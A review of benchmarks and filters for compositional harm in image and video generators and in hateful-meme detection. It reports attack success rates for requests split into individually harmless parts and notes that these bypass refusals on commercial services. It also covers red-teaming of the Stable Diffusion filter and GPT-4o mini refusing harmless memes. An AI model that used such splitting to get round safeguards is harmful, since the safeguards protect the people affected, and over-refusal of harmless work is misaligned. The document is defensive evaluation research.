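A comparison between routes is fair only if the requests aim at the same picture. In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) built such a comparison for unified models, which handle both language and images. For each type of harm, they collected "unsafe triggers", the smallest details that make a request break the rules. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then placed each trigger in an ordinary scene, producing 781 descriptions of target pictures.

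Gemini turned every target into four requests: a written prompt, an edit of one picture, a merger of two pictures, and a conversation with a written prompt followed by three edits. Its instructions required each component to seem safe alone, and experts removed poor cases. The full test covers 15 models and has 6,802 requests, some of them from three tasks with text answers. Three vision-language models judged the results, and on a sample, their average ratings had a 0.96 correlation with people's ratings.

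These are the attack success rates for the ten models that can edit pictures:

| Model | Text | Editing | Merging | Four-turn conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 29.0% | 34.8% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 51.6% | 43.5% | 53.9% |
| Qwen-Image | 73.1% | 57.4% | – | 53.9% |
| BAGEL | 66.8% | 55.0% | – | 60.2% |
| UniPic 2.0 | 65.3% | 54.9% | – | 42.7% |
| UniLiP | 60.5% | 36.2% | – | 46.7% |
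| UniWorld-V1 | 59.6% | 45.5% | 28.5% | 36.0% |
| SEED-X | 57.8% | 44.4% | – | 23.0% |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8% | 44.9% | 26.1% | 17.4% |
| Nexus-GEN | 42.6% | 40.2% | 28.2% | 19.4% |

GPT-5 produced harmful images more often from merging and multi-turn editing than from plain text. Gemini 2.5 did so from edits and multi-turn editing, but not from merging. All eight open models produced harmful images most often from plain text. Lee and colleagues emphasise that violations rise with merging and multi-turn editing, but merging was worse than text for only one of the five models that support it, and multi-turn editing was worse for only two of the ten models.

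Splitting a request probably has two opposite effects on the rate of harmful output. It makes the request harder to carry out, which lowers the rate, and harder to recognise as harmful, which raises the rate if the service would otherwise have refused. Lee and colleagues say the open models generate output however unsafe the request is, so only the first effect applies to them.

The severity ratings support this explanation for GPT-5. The judges gave 0 for a refusal, 1 for a harmless output, and 2 or 3 for a harmful one. If $h$ is the harmful share, $s$ the average rating of harmful outputs and $m$ the average rating overall, the share of refusals $r$ is:

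$$r = 1 + (s-1)h - m$$

GPT-5 averaged 0.78 for written requests and 1.27 for mergers. Since $s$ lies between 2 and 3, it must have refused between 48% and 74% of the written requests and between 8% and 43% of the mergers. This assumes that the two published averages weight the requests in the same way. The ranges don't overlap, so GPT-5 seems to have refused mergers less often, even though both kinds of request were for the same pictures.

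In TwoHamsters, by contrast, GPT-image-2 made more harmful pictures from text prompts than from merging or editing images. Most of the text prompts had already succeeded, so there were few refusals that splitting the request could avoid.

UniSAFE has no realisation rate, so a badly drawn picture counts as safe. It also includes explicit harm, such as adding hateful symbols to a building, so its rates of harmful output don't measure compositional harm alone.

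People can also deliberately split a request into parts that pass the checks. *Hidden Dangers of Compositional Generation*, a CVPR 2026 conference paper, reports that this significantly raised attack success rates on several open and commercial models.

### Judging an edit with and without the request

*Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents Uni-SafeBench, which tests 16 models with 2,939 harmful requests across seven tasks. It has no merging or multi-turn task, and its 314 cases that pair a harmless picture with a harmless question require text answers. Only three of the models could do all seven tasks, including editing.

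Editing had the worst safety results of the seven tasks. This is weaker evidence than UniSAFE's about editing as a route to harmful images, because Peng and colleagues wrote new editing requests but took their requests for pictures from an existing collection. The edits may have asked for things that models are less likely to refuse.

Uni-SafeBench is more informative about what an image filter can miss. An automatic judge classed 36.0% of the edited pictures as unsafe when it also had a summary of the request's harmful intent, and 17.8% of the same pictures when it had only the picture. At least half of the edits it flagged with the summary therefore passed without it. A much larger judge flagged 42.3% with the summary and 26.1% without it.

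The original judge agreed with human labels on 93% of edits when it had the summary and 80% when it didn't. People also agreed with each other less when they had only the picture. For example, Peng and colleagues point out that a request to make someone look injured may change the picture only slightly.

The harm is explicit in that request, so the request isn't compositional, but the same problem applies to the beach with the missing sign. The summary also gave the judge an unrealistic advantage, because the model that wrote it already had the request's harm category. A filter in a working service would have to determine the category itself.

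### When a video develops the harm

A video generator can add harm that nobody requested. *TrajShield* (2026) gives the example of a prompt for two men having a heated argument in a parking lot. The model may continue the story plausibly by making the men gesture aggressively and then fight. A prompt filter can't find the fight in the prompt because the generator adds it later.

*TrajShield* defines the risk of a video with $T$ frames as:

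$$R = \max_{1 \le t_1 \le t_2 \le T} S(v_{t_1:t_2})$$

Here $v_{t_1:t_2}$ is the stretch of video from frame $t_1$ to frame $t_2$, and $S$ is 1 if that stretch is unsafe and 0 otherwise. The whole video is unsafe if any stretch is. A ten-second video at 24 frames per second has 240 frames but 28,920 stretches. A filter that checks each frame separately covers only the 240 one-frame stretches, so it would miss the drinker who drives away if every frame looked harmless.

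Under the formula, a later scene cannot make an earlier one count as safe. If a fight turns out to be a rehearsal for a play, the stretch with the fight may still count as unsafe, which would make the whole video count as unsafe. A safety check based on this definition could therefore block harmless stories with a misleading opening.

Harm can also depend on the starting picture. *SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pairs 392 starting frames with written prompts. In one example, the frame shows two presidential candidates and the prompt asks for them to hug, which would produce a false record of a meeting. Some other prompts are not harmless by themselves, including one that describes a stabbing.

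Ma and colleagues tested five video models, all from 2023 or 2024, and had GPT-4o rate frames from the results. CogVideoX had the highest average harm score, 44.5, and Runway's Gen-3 Turbo the lowest, 17.1. They also had the highest and lowest video quality scores, respectively, so poor video quality probably explains some of the apparent safety here too. Filters that checked only the text or only the picture failed about 80% of the time in seven of the ten harm categories.

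### Adding sound and more inputs

Current video generators can accept text, pictures, sound and video together. *Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested all 11 ways of combining two or more of these, using 11,024 harmful requests. Only 1,450 of the requests (13%) consist entirely of inputs that are harmless on their own. In the rest, at least one input is openly harmful, so the overall results are weak evidence about compositional harm.

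A group of 725 requests is closer to the problem of scenes. Jiang and colleagues split an event into ordered fragments, each harmless alone, and presented them as different kinds of input. They drew on SceneSplit, an earlier test that covers only written requests for video. Three experts judged every video. These are the attack success rates, with direct requests for comparison:

| Generator | Direct requests | Split into ordered fragments |
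|---|---|---|
| LTX-2 | 96.2% | 88.0% |
| daVinci-MagiHuman | 88.5% | 70.8% |
| MiniMax-H3 | 82.1% | 59.5% |
| Seedance 2.0 | 31.2% | 42.1% |

Seedance 2.0 is a commercial service with its own safeguards, and the other three are open models. As in UniSAFE, splitting a request lowered the rate of harmful output for the open models and raised it for the service that can refuse, here Seedance 2.0. The comparison is less controlled than UniSAFE's, though, because the direct and split requests came from different sources.

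Seedance 2.0 also produced harmful videos much more often when the inputs included text. Combining the published figures gives a rate of 45% with text and 17% without. LTX-2's rate was above 90% for every combination of inputs without text, so such requests aren't generally too vague to carry out. Seedance may check them more strictly or follow them less reliably.

The experts were necessary because automatic judges did poorly. Three models were unanimous on only 62% of the videos, compared with 96% for the experts, and Jiang and colleagues found that the models missed harm arising from sound and picture together. Automatic scores for video with sound are therefore less trustworthy than those for still pictures, where UniSAFE's judges matched people well.

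A service can also check all the inputs together before it makes the video. *ConceptGuard* (2025) does this for a prompt and a starting picture, and includes a test set of 2,085 samples. Jiang and colleagues tested two existing detectors that accept every kind of input. Qwen3-Omni caught 74% of direct requests but 49% of split ones, and GuardReasoner-Omni caught 86% and 52%, respectively.

Two models missed the same openly harmful input more often as Jiang and colleagues added harmless inputs to it. Qwen3-Omni's recall fell from 79% to 60% and GuardReasoner-Omni's from 73% to 56%. A check of a whole editing history could have the same weakness, since the history may contain many harmless steps.

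Jiang and colleagues' detector, PerceptGuard, caught 85% of direct requests and 92% of split ones. It flagged 8.6% of 550 harmless requests, compared with 10.2% for Qwen3-Omni and 24.0% for GuardReasoner-Omni. When harmless inputs combined into a harmful request during training, PerceptGuard was penalized unless its risk score for the whole was at least 0.2 above its highest score for any part.

That rule isn't enough by itself. If every part scores 0.02 and the whole scores 0.22, the rule is satisfied, but the detector still allows the request because 0.22 is below its threshold of 0.5. PerceptGuard was therefore also trained on requests labeled safe or unsafe. Adding this rule and two related ones to those labels raised its recall on the full test from 71% to 76%, and adding training on explanations and types of attack raised it to 86%. It may do worse on unfamiliar ways of splitting a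 request, because its training covered the same types of attack as the test.

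## What hateful meme datasets show about combined meaning

In this field, a meme is a picture with a short text printed on it. Researchers have spent years testing whether software can recognise hate that comes from the picture and the words together, and this work goes back further than the tests of generated pictures. Detectors trained on the best-known collection of memes are now almost as accurate as people on that collection, but they are much less accurate on memes from elsewhere.

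### Building the dataset

Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, describe how a team at Facebook built that collection, called Hateful Memes. They defined hate as an attack on people because of characteristics such as ethnicity, religion, sex or disability. Trained annotators from an outside company then worked in four phases:

1. They began with over a million pictures from public social media groups in the United States. Removing duplicates and pictures that weren't memes left 162,000. The annotators discarded memes that weren't in English or that contained nudity, calls to violence or slurs, which left about 46,000. For each of these they looked for a stock photograph from Getty Images that would preserve the meme's meaning, and dropped the meme if they found none.
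2. They rebuilt each meme by placing the original words on the new photograph.
3. A different group of annotators rated each new meme as hateful, not hateful or unclear, and experts settled serious disagreements.
4. For each hateful meme, annotators tried to make benign confounders by changing as little as possible of the picture or the words until the meme was no longer hateful.

The annotators spent an average of 27 minutes on each of the 10,000 finished memes, or about 4,500 hours in all. The original test set has five types of meme:

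| Type of meme | Share of the test set | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful only in combination | 40% | Hateful |
| Hateful in the picture or the words alone | 10% | Hateful |
| Words of a hateful meme with a new picture | 20% | Not hateful |
| Picture of a hateful meme with new words | 20% | Not hateful |
| Other harmless memes | 10% | Not hateful |

The fourth phase also showed whether the hate was in the picture or the words. If no change of words could make a meme harmless, the picture was hateful. The words were probably hateful if changing the picture could not make the meme harmless, although a suitable picture might not have existed. Almost all the memes with hate in one part had it in the words. This is weak evidence about pictures in general, because the annotators had already replaced every original picture with a stock photograph, and a commercial agency is unlikely to sell many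 hateful ones.

*A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (Lippe, Holla and colleagues, 2020) reports that the training set contains 1,300 memes that are hateful only in combination and 1,750 that are hateful in one part alone. A detector can therefore learn to recognise more than half of the hateful training examples without combining image and text, but only a fifth of the hateful memes in the original test set can be recognised this way.

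### What the confounders force a detector to do

Kiela and colleagues illustrate the idea with memes that are mean but not hateful, to avoid printing real hate. The caption "love the way you smell today" is an insult on a photograph of a skunk and a compliment on a photograph of roses. Changing the skunk's caption to "skunks have a very particular smell" makes the meme just a statement about skunks.

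A classifier that receives only the words must give the skunk meme and the roses meme the same label, because their words are identical. The correct labels are opposite, so it gets exactly one right. A classifier that receives only the picture has the same problem with the two skunk memes.

Reused words and pictures limit how well a text-only or picture-only classifier can do on the whole test. Suppose each harmless meme that reuses a hateful meme's words is paired with a different hateful meme. These pairs make up 40% of the test set. A text-only classifier gives both memes in a pair the same label, so it gets one of them wrong and can score at most 80% overall. The same limit applies to a picture-only classifier. Kiela and colleagues' text-only model scored 62.8% and their two picture-only models scored about 52.5%, when guessing would give 50%.

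Even with the confounders, however, a detector only needs to add up evidence. The three memes follow the "and" pattern, which has synergy but can still be classified with an additive score. Crossing pairs would need a fourth meme, in which the factual sentence became hateful when placed on the roses, and the annotators had no instruction to make one.

Kiela and colleagues found that models which process the picture and words together from an early stage generally did better than those which process them separately. Averaging the outputs of a picture model and a text model gave 63.2%, hardly better than text alone, while the best joint model reached 69.5%. Joint models' scores also depended on how the picture was described. One scored 62.8%, slightly below the averaging method, with a basic description of the picture, and 67.7% with a description based on detected objects.

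Lippe and colleagues saw a similar weakness in their models, which did quite well on harmless memes made by changing a hateful meme's words but poorly on those made by keeping the words and changing the picture. This suggests that the models relied too heavily on the text. To correct this, the team showed them more of the difficult memes during training.

### Has the gap to people closed?

A separate group of annotators labelled the test set and agreed with the official labels 84.7% of the time, which is the figure usually cited as human accuracy on it.

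The best software score from 2020 differs between versions of the paper by Kiela and colleagues. *Classification of Multimodal Hate Speech* (Zhong, 2020) quotes 64.73%, while the revised version gives 69.47%. Zhong notes that about 10% of the training labels changed between the two phases of a public competition on the dataset, which may account for the difference.

More than 3,300 people entered that competition. Facebook AI's *Hateful Memes Challenge winners* (2020) reports an AUROC of 0.845 for the top entry. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random hateful meme above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. *Hateful Memes*, the competition page from its host DrivenData, reports that the top five entries were 70% to 75% accurate.

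Those accuracies came from a new test set of 2,000 memes. By Lippe and colleagues' count, 674 were harmless memes chosen because an existing model had misclassified them, which made the set harder. But only 729 were hateful, which made high accuracy easier to reach, since labeling every meme harmless would have scored 63.6%.

| Detector | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84.7% | – |
| Best 2020 baseline, original figure | 64.7% | – |
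| Best 2020 baseline, revised figure | 69.5% | 0.754 |
| Top five competition entries, 2020 (new test set) | 70–75% | 0.79–0.845 |
| GPT-4o without special training, tested in 2025 | 65.0% | – |
| Qwen2-VL-7B with special training, 2025 | 82.1% | 0.911 |
| MemeTAG, 2026 | 74.1% | 0.822 |

The 82.1% comes from Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Fine-Tuning of Large Multimodal Models for Hateful Meme Detection*. They first trained Qwen2-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, to label memes. They then taught a small added network to turn each meme into a list of numbers, so that memes with the same label would have similar lists. For each meme, the training software finds a similar meme with the same label and a similar one with the opposite label. If $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the similarities to these two, the software tries to reduce this penalty:

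$$L = -\log\frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+}+e^{s^-}}$$

With similarities of 0.9 and 0.8, the penalty is 0.64. If training reduces the second figure, the similarity to the opposite-label meme, to 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.37. Confounders suit this method because a detector that relies on words would treat the skunk and roses memes as similar. Even so, leaving out this second stage lowered accuracy only from 82.1% to 81.4%.

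Detectors trained on this dataset have almost closed the gap to people, with 2.6 points remaining. If Mei, Chen and colleagues used the original test set of 1,000 memes, their score has a margin of error of about plus or minus 2.4 points. A gap this small is also hard to interpret because the organisers had to revise a tenth of the training labels.

Later work has brought smaller gains or measured different things. *MemeTAG* (2026) scored lower but beat the detectors in its own comparison. In *ExPO-HM*, Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model to explain its reasoning before labelling a meme, as human moderators learn to do from a policy manual. Earlier systems that explained first had done worse than models trained to give the label directly. ExPO-HM did better than the direct models, but on PrideMM, a collection of memes about LGBTQ+ people, it beat the best of them by only 0.3 points,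 according to figures in *MemeLogos* (2026).

General-purpose models do worse without special training. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) tested four of them on 354 memes from another collection. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled 78.8% correctly, GPT-5.5 69.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 68.4% and Kimi K2.6 61.8%. Their makers have since released newer models. The human accuracy of 84.7% doesn't apply to these memes.

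Some of this weakness may come from how broadly a model defines harm. In *MemeLogos*, GPT-5.5 caught only 57% of the harmful memes, but 87% of those it flagged were harmful. A detector trained for the task caught 89% with the same precision. GPT-5.5 may have understood many of the memes it missed but applied a narrower definition of harm than the annotators did.

Other errors occur when a model misses a meme's point. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that Qwen2-7B, a small, older model, perfectly described a meme about a family trip to Mexico but missed the cruel irony that made it hateful.

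### Shortcuts

The highest accuracy reported from the competition exceeded the human figure, but it came from a pattern that the confounders had created. Zhong noticed that many memes came in groups of three, in which one meme shared its picture with the second and its words with the third. That first meme was nearly always the hateful one, so anyone could identify it by matching pictures and words across the test set, without knowing what any of the memes meant.

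This rule was right for about 98% of the triples in the development set. Triples made up about 40% of the memes, so the rule alone accounted for about 39 points of accuracy. Using a similar rule for pairs as well, Zhong reported 86.8% accuracy, an AUROC of 0.923 and first place, although Facebook AI's list of winners doesn't include Zhong. Zhong acknowledged that the rules might not be practical in the real world, where a hateful meme wouldn't necessarily reach a filter together with its harmless variants.

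The shortcut doesn't explain the 82.1% that Mei, Chen and colleagues report on the dataset, because the classifier takes one meme at a time and so can't compare memes within the test set.

Other collections have different flaws. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) points out that many memes in Harm-P, a collection about American politics, appear in both the training and test sets, so a detector can score well by memorising them. In *MemeLogos*'s main comparison, a version of CLIP trained on pictures alone scored 80.3%, and adding the text raised this only to 80.8%. A high score on those memes is therefore weak evidence that a detector combines picture and text.

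*FBHM* (Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) is designed to expose such shortcuts. Its 5,000 memes combine 25 rhetorical forms of hate with 10 target groups, so that neither the form nor the group reveals the correct label. Vision-language models that were highly accurate on standard datasets performed almost at random on these memes. The paper concludes that the models had relied on peculiarities of the standard datasets.

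That conclusion is plausible but may be too strong. Adjusting the models with as few as 500 examples, based on 50 original memes, raised performance by about 30 points. The models may already have had much of the necessary ability without having learned which memes counted as hateful in the new test. They may also have learned peculiarities of that test.

### Memes found online

The memes in the Hateful Memes dataset are more uniform than those found online. Its designers rebuilt every meme on a stock photograph and supplied the words as separate text. *Memes in the Wild* (Kirk, Jun and colleagues, 2021) compared the dataset with 2,840 memes from Pinterest. About 15% of the Pinterest memes were text on a plain background and 7% were screenshots, such as pictures of conversations, while Hateful Memes has almost none of either.

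Kirk and colleagues took detectors trained on Hateful Memes and ran them on both collections. The scores below are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and are high only if a detector catches most hateful memes and most of the memes it flags are hateful.

| Detector | Facebook memes, words supplied | Facebook memes, words extracted by software | Pinterest memes, words extracted by software |
|---|---|---|---|
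| Picture and text models, averaged | 0.499 | 0.471 | 0.377 |
| Joint model | 0.396 | 0.328 | 0.351 |
| Text only | 0.408 | 0.320 | 0.327 |
| CLIP, picture only | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.569 |

The results partly support the objection that the constructed memes are too easy. Three of these detectors did worse on Pinterest memes than on Facebook memes whose words were supplied as text. But two of the three did at least as badly on the Facebook memes when software extracted the words, so poor text recognition explains their drop better than any difference in content. CLIP, which received no separate text, did slightly better on the Pinterest memes.

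The Pinterest labels are also rough. Kirk and colleagues labelled a meme hateful if it appeared in a search for slurs or terms such as "offensive memes", and harmless if it appeared in a search for words such as "wholesome". If a search for "offensive memes" returned a harmless joke, a detector that correctly classified it as harmless would have been marked wrong.

Mei, Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by training on one human-labelled collection and testing on another. Qwen2-VL-7B trained on HarMeme, which contains political memes about COVID-19, had an accuracy of 55.4% on Hateful Memes, compared with 82.1% when trained on Hateful Memes itself. When trained on Hateful Memes, it scored 52.2% on HarMeme, compared with 88.1% when trained on HarMeme.

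Letting the detector look up labelled examples from the new collection recovered much of the lost accuracy. For each meme, the detector found the most similar examples and took a vote of their labels, with closer matches counting for more. This raised accuracy to 69.3% on Hateful Memes and 81.7% on HarMeme without retraining the detector, and the gains levelled off at about 20 examples.

A detector that compares posts with a library of labelled memes works well for memes that follow the news, because an operator can add a new joke to the library the same day. But someone must first notice and label the joke, and until then the detector can only compare it with older memes.

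Hateful memes also make up a far smaller share of memes on real networks than in the test set, where half are hateful. The best 2025 system had an error rate of roughly 18% on the test. If one meme in 100 were hateful, a detector that misjudged 18% of both hateful and harmless memes would flag about 22 harmless memes for each hateful one it caught. Matching human accuracy on the test therefore doesn't make a detector good enough to remove memes automatically.

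### Labels that depend on the target

Kiela and colleagues measured a Cohen's kappa of 0.68 between annotators, which they call moderate agreement. A kappa of 0 means agreement by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Labelling is difficult partly because their definition of hate depends on the target. Attacking a terrorist organisation doesn't count as hate, but equating that organisation with an ethnic group does. An attack on a famous person counts only if it concerns a protected characteristic.

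*ArGuard Shared Task* (2026), a competition based on 5,000 Arabic memes, uses a similar rule and labels offensive memes as not hateful if they don't target a protected group. The same insult could therefore be labeled not hateful above a photograph of a football team and hateful above one of a religious congregation. A detector may need to combine the picture with the words to identify the target, and then needs the policy to determine whether the target is protected.

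### Refusals by GPT-4o mini

A model that can interpret a picture and its words together may still fail to do so if a filter on just one of them stops it first. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (Selvanayagam and Kurti, 2025) looked for signs of this in GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that became the default for free ChatGPT users in July 2024.

Selvanayagam and Kurti gave GPT-4o mini 500 memes from the Hateful Memes training set and asked it to describe the picture, interpret the words, explain how the two interact and give a verdict. Of the 487 usable results, 144 were refusals. They then sent the picture from each refused meme again, with a neutral request to analyse its content. If the model refused again, they attributed the original refusal to the picture, and if it answered, they attributed it to the words. They attributed 72 refusals to each.

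The paper concludes that two separate filters, one for pictures and one for text, block memes before the model can consider the picture and text together. For example, the model refused a popular meme picture of Leonardo DiCaprio laughing and a neutral photograph of a Pride parade.

The experiment doesn't establish that conclusion, because the researchers never sent the words alone. If the model refuses a meme but accepts its picture, the trigger could be the words or the combination. The study needed to rule out the combination, since a refusal on that basis would suggest that the model read the words and picture together. Picture files in Hateful Memes also have the words printed on them, so unless the researchers removed the words, the "picture alone" was still the whole meme. Finally, they changed the request, which could have affected whether the model refused.

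The study is better evidence of over-blocking. Selvanayagam and Kurti counted refusals as verdicts of "hateful". Their results table is described as excluding refusals, but its entries add up to 487, the total with refusals included. If the table does include them, the model flagged 217 memes, 113 hateful and 104 harmless. Since 144 of the flags were refusals and only 113 flagged memes were hateful, at least 31 refusals must have been for harmless memes.

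The confounders would allow a more direct test. A filter that responds only to the photograph should refuse it whatever words are printed on it, while a model that uses the whole meme should refuse the hateful version more often than the harmless one with the same photograph. Harmless memes with the same text as a hateful one allow the same comparison for words.

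## What standard safety filters miss

Most image filters look for a fixed set of harms, such as nudity or gore, and a picture of a syringe beside white powder contains none of them. In the TwoHamsters study, six filters that examine only the picture caught between 0% and 53% of the harmful combinations. A filter that checks the prompt caught 83%, but judging from the published figures, it also flagged about a third of the harmless items.

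### How the filters work

Nudity detectors have the narrowest task. NudeNet detects nudity and exposed body parts, and LAION, which publishes large sets of training images, offers a similar detector based on CLIP embeddings. Neither is designed to detect objects such as syringes.

The filter that comes with Stable Diffusion compares each finished picture with a list of forbidden concepts. Its developers published the code but not the names of the concepts, which Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, later worked out. The filter uses CLIP to turn the picture into an embedding $x$ and compares it with 17 stored embeddings, $c_1$ to $c_{17}$, each made from a short text. It blocks the picture if this holds for any of them:

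$$\frac{x \cdot c_k}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert c_k \rVert} > t_k$$

The left side is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The number $t_k$ is the threshold for that concept. All 17 concepts concern nudity or sexual content, not drugs or violence, so the filter passes the syringe and powder no matter how well CLIP represents them.

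The filter has one rule about combinations. If a picture is close to any of three other concepts, all describing children, the filter lowers its 17 thresholds, which makes it stricter. Someone had to anticipate that combination, just as someone has to fill in a table of forbidden pairs.

Filters that compare embeddings can also block harmless images. When Rando and colleagues requested pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the filter blocked 8 of 15 harmless results. It blocked none when they replaced the name with "Joe Biden" or "a man".

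Q16 covers a much wider range of harm. *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting, 2022) introduced it as a tool for documenting image collections. It is named after a question in a standard questionnaire, which asks whether the data might be offensive, insulting, threatening or upsetting. Q16 compares a picture's CLIP embedding with two learned reference points, one for acceptable pictures and one for inappropriate ones, and labels the picture according to which is closer.

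To set those points, Schramowski and colleagues used photographs that 2,716 people had rated for morality. They treated 962 with low ratings as inappropriate and 712 with high ratings as acceptable. The best version classified 96.3% of these correctly, but the test left out another 1,267 photographs with middling ratings, presumably the hardest to judge. Q16 flagged broadly on purpose because a person was supposed to review the results. It flagged about 40,000 of the 1.2 million pictures in ImageNet.

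MultiHeaded adds five small classifiers to a CLIP embedding, each for a different kind of harm. LLaVA-Guard and PerspectiveVision are vision-language models with extra training in moderation. NSFW-T, the prompt filter in the TwoHamsters test, is a text classifier that doesn't receive the image.

### Do the embeddings capture arrangement?

Early tests suggested that CLIP treats a sentence as a "bag of words", ignoring word order. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) contains 400 sets of two pictures and two captions, and the captions in each set use the same words in a different order. In one set, one caption describes a tree in a shopping cart and the other describes a shopping cart in a tree. To pass a set, a model must score both correct matches above both wrong ones. CLIP passed 8.0% of the sets, while people passed 85.5% and random scores would pass 16.7%. A model can do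 worse than chance if it scores one picture higher whatever the caption, because it then fails every time.

Models of this type are still poor at the task. In *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) tested 22 of them on pairs of pictures that differed by a single edit, and the best model passed only 13.9% of the pairs. The models passed 17% to 52% of pairs when the edit changed one object's colour, but 21 of the 22 passed at most 5.8% when two objects swapped colours. Vision-language models can do better, though Delisle and Perona had to score them differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 42.5% of a sample of 200 pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 12% and 13%.

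The strict scoring may make the models look worse than they are. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, checked whether the two correct matches had a higher total score than the two wrong ones, which cancels out any general preference for one picture. On Winoground, this raised the result for SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, from 10% to 67%, and for GPT-4.1 from 70% to 91%. Guessing would get 50% under this rule, so SigLIP is only slightly sensitive to word order. A filter can't use this method because it receives one picture at a time and has no swapped version to compare it with.

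Some of the missing information is present in CLIP's picture embeddings but gets lost when CLIP compares a picture with a text. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested CLIP on computer-drawn scenes of two coloured shapes. A simple classifier using the picture embedding named a given shape's colour correctly 96% of the time, but CLIP chose the right caption over one with the colours swapped only 56% of the time. This may be one reason why filters with trained classifiers can learn combinations that a comparison with fixed texts would miss.

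The Stable Diffusion filter passes the syringe and the powder because it has no entry for that pair, not because it is poor at detecting how objects are arranged. If it had an entry, a list of the objects in the image would be enough to recognise the pair. Arrangement matters more when the harm depends on who does what, such as an adult handing a wine bottle to a child.

### Results on the TwoHamsters pairs

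Zhang and colleagues tested the filters on harmful pictures that FLUX.1 had made from their prompts, and on a smaller number of harmless generated pictures. The last column below isn't in their paper but is calculated from their other figures.

| Filter | What it checks | Recall | Accuracy | Precision | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion filter | Picture | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% | 0% |
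| LAION's nudity detector | Picture | 0.6% | 8.4% | 100.0% | 0% |
| MultiHeaded | Picture | 21.5% | 27.6% | 99.8% | 0.6% |
| PerspectiveVision | Picture | 24.7% | 30.6% | 99.6% | 1.2% |
| LLaVA-Guard | Picture | 46.9% | 51.0% | 99.8% | 1.0% |
| Q16 | Picture | 52.9% | 56.5% | 99.8% | 1.2% |
| NSFW-T | Prompt | 83.1% | 81.6% | 96.5% | 35% |
| NSFW-T plus Q16 | Prompt and picture, separately | 92.1% | 89.9% | 96.8% | 35% |

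Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful.

The table includes no filter that checks the prompt and the picture together. Zhang and colleagues class the last entry as a joint evaluator, but neither of its parts receives both. The items missed by NSFW-T and Q16 overlap almost exactly as much as chance would predict, although Zhang and colleagues describe the two filters as catching complementary sets of harmful items. NSFW-T missed 16.9% of the harmful items and Q16 missed 47.1%, so if their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss 8.0%. The combined filter missed 7.9%.

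LLaVA-Guard caught fewer than half of the harmful pictures when it filtered them without a description of the possible harm. This is surprising because the same model had helped to check the test set with such a description for each picture. Without the descriptions, it may have recognised the objects but failed to make the connection. However, its performance with them is unknown because experts made the final decision on disputed pictures.

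All of these filters are openly available, and several date from 2022 or 2023. Large commercial services run their own systems, which may do better or worse.

### Calculating the false-positive rate

About 92% of the items in this test are harmful, so accuracy and precision look good for any filter that flags a lot. The Stable Diffusion filter caught no harmful pictures, so it was correct only on harmless ones. If it flagged nothing, its accuracy of 7.88% equals the share of harmless items. This fits the 500 harmless prompts with several concepts in TwoHamsters, which would make up 7.87% of a test with all 5,851 harmful prompts.

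A filter that flagged everything would have an accuracy of 92.1% and an F1 score of 0.959, both higher than any in the table. Zhang and colleagues warn that the high proportion of harmful examples inflates precision, and they recommend recall and F1 instead. But flagging everything also gives perfect recall, so a filter that flags too much can still score well on both recommended measures.

The false-positive rate does expose it. For NSFW-T, the calculation takes three steps:

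1. The filter caught 83.07% of the harmful items, which made up 92.12% of the test. These correct answers account for $0.8307 \times 0.9212 = 76.5\%$ of all items.
2. Its accuracy was 81.6%. The remaining correct answers, $81.6\% - 76.5\% = 5.1\%$ of all items, must be harmless ones that it passed.
3. Harmless items made up 7.88% of the test, so the filter passed $5.1 / 7.88$, or about 65% of them, and flagged the other 35%.

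Calculating from the published precision also gives 35%, and the same calculation gives 35% for the combined filter. For Q16, it gives about 1.2%, or roughly 6 of 500 pictures.

### If one request in 1,000 were harmful

In everyday use, harmful requests are a small minority. If $\pi$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, a filter's precision is:

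$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose one request in 1,000 were harmful. Out of a million requests, the combined filter would catch 921 of the 1,000 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 353,000 others, for a precision of about 0.3%. NSFW-T alone would have a precision of 0.2%. Q16 would catch only 529 of the harmful requests, but it would wrongly flag far fewer others, about 12,000, for a precision of 4%.

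The filter with the highest recall in the table would be unusable at this setting because it blocks a third of harmless requests. An operator could raise its flagging threshold, but recall would then fall by an unknown amount. Q16 is more realistic, although even its flags would need a second check.

These estimates come from 500 harmless items that may not resemble everyday requests. If the harmless prompts contained unusual combinations, the prompt filter's false-positive rate could be much lower in normal use. Q16's rate is based on about six mistakes, so the true rate could easily be half or double that.

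### Why the prompt filter caught so many

Zhang and colleagues suggest that NSFW-T did well because its training data included both explicit and implicit harm. The test prompts probably helped too, because a language model had written them to convey the harm. Such a prompt may describe what someone is doing with a syringe, which gives a text classifier more to detect than "a syringe and some white powder on a table". A user who typed the plainer prompt could still get a picture that suggests drug use.

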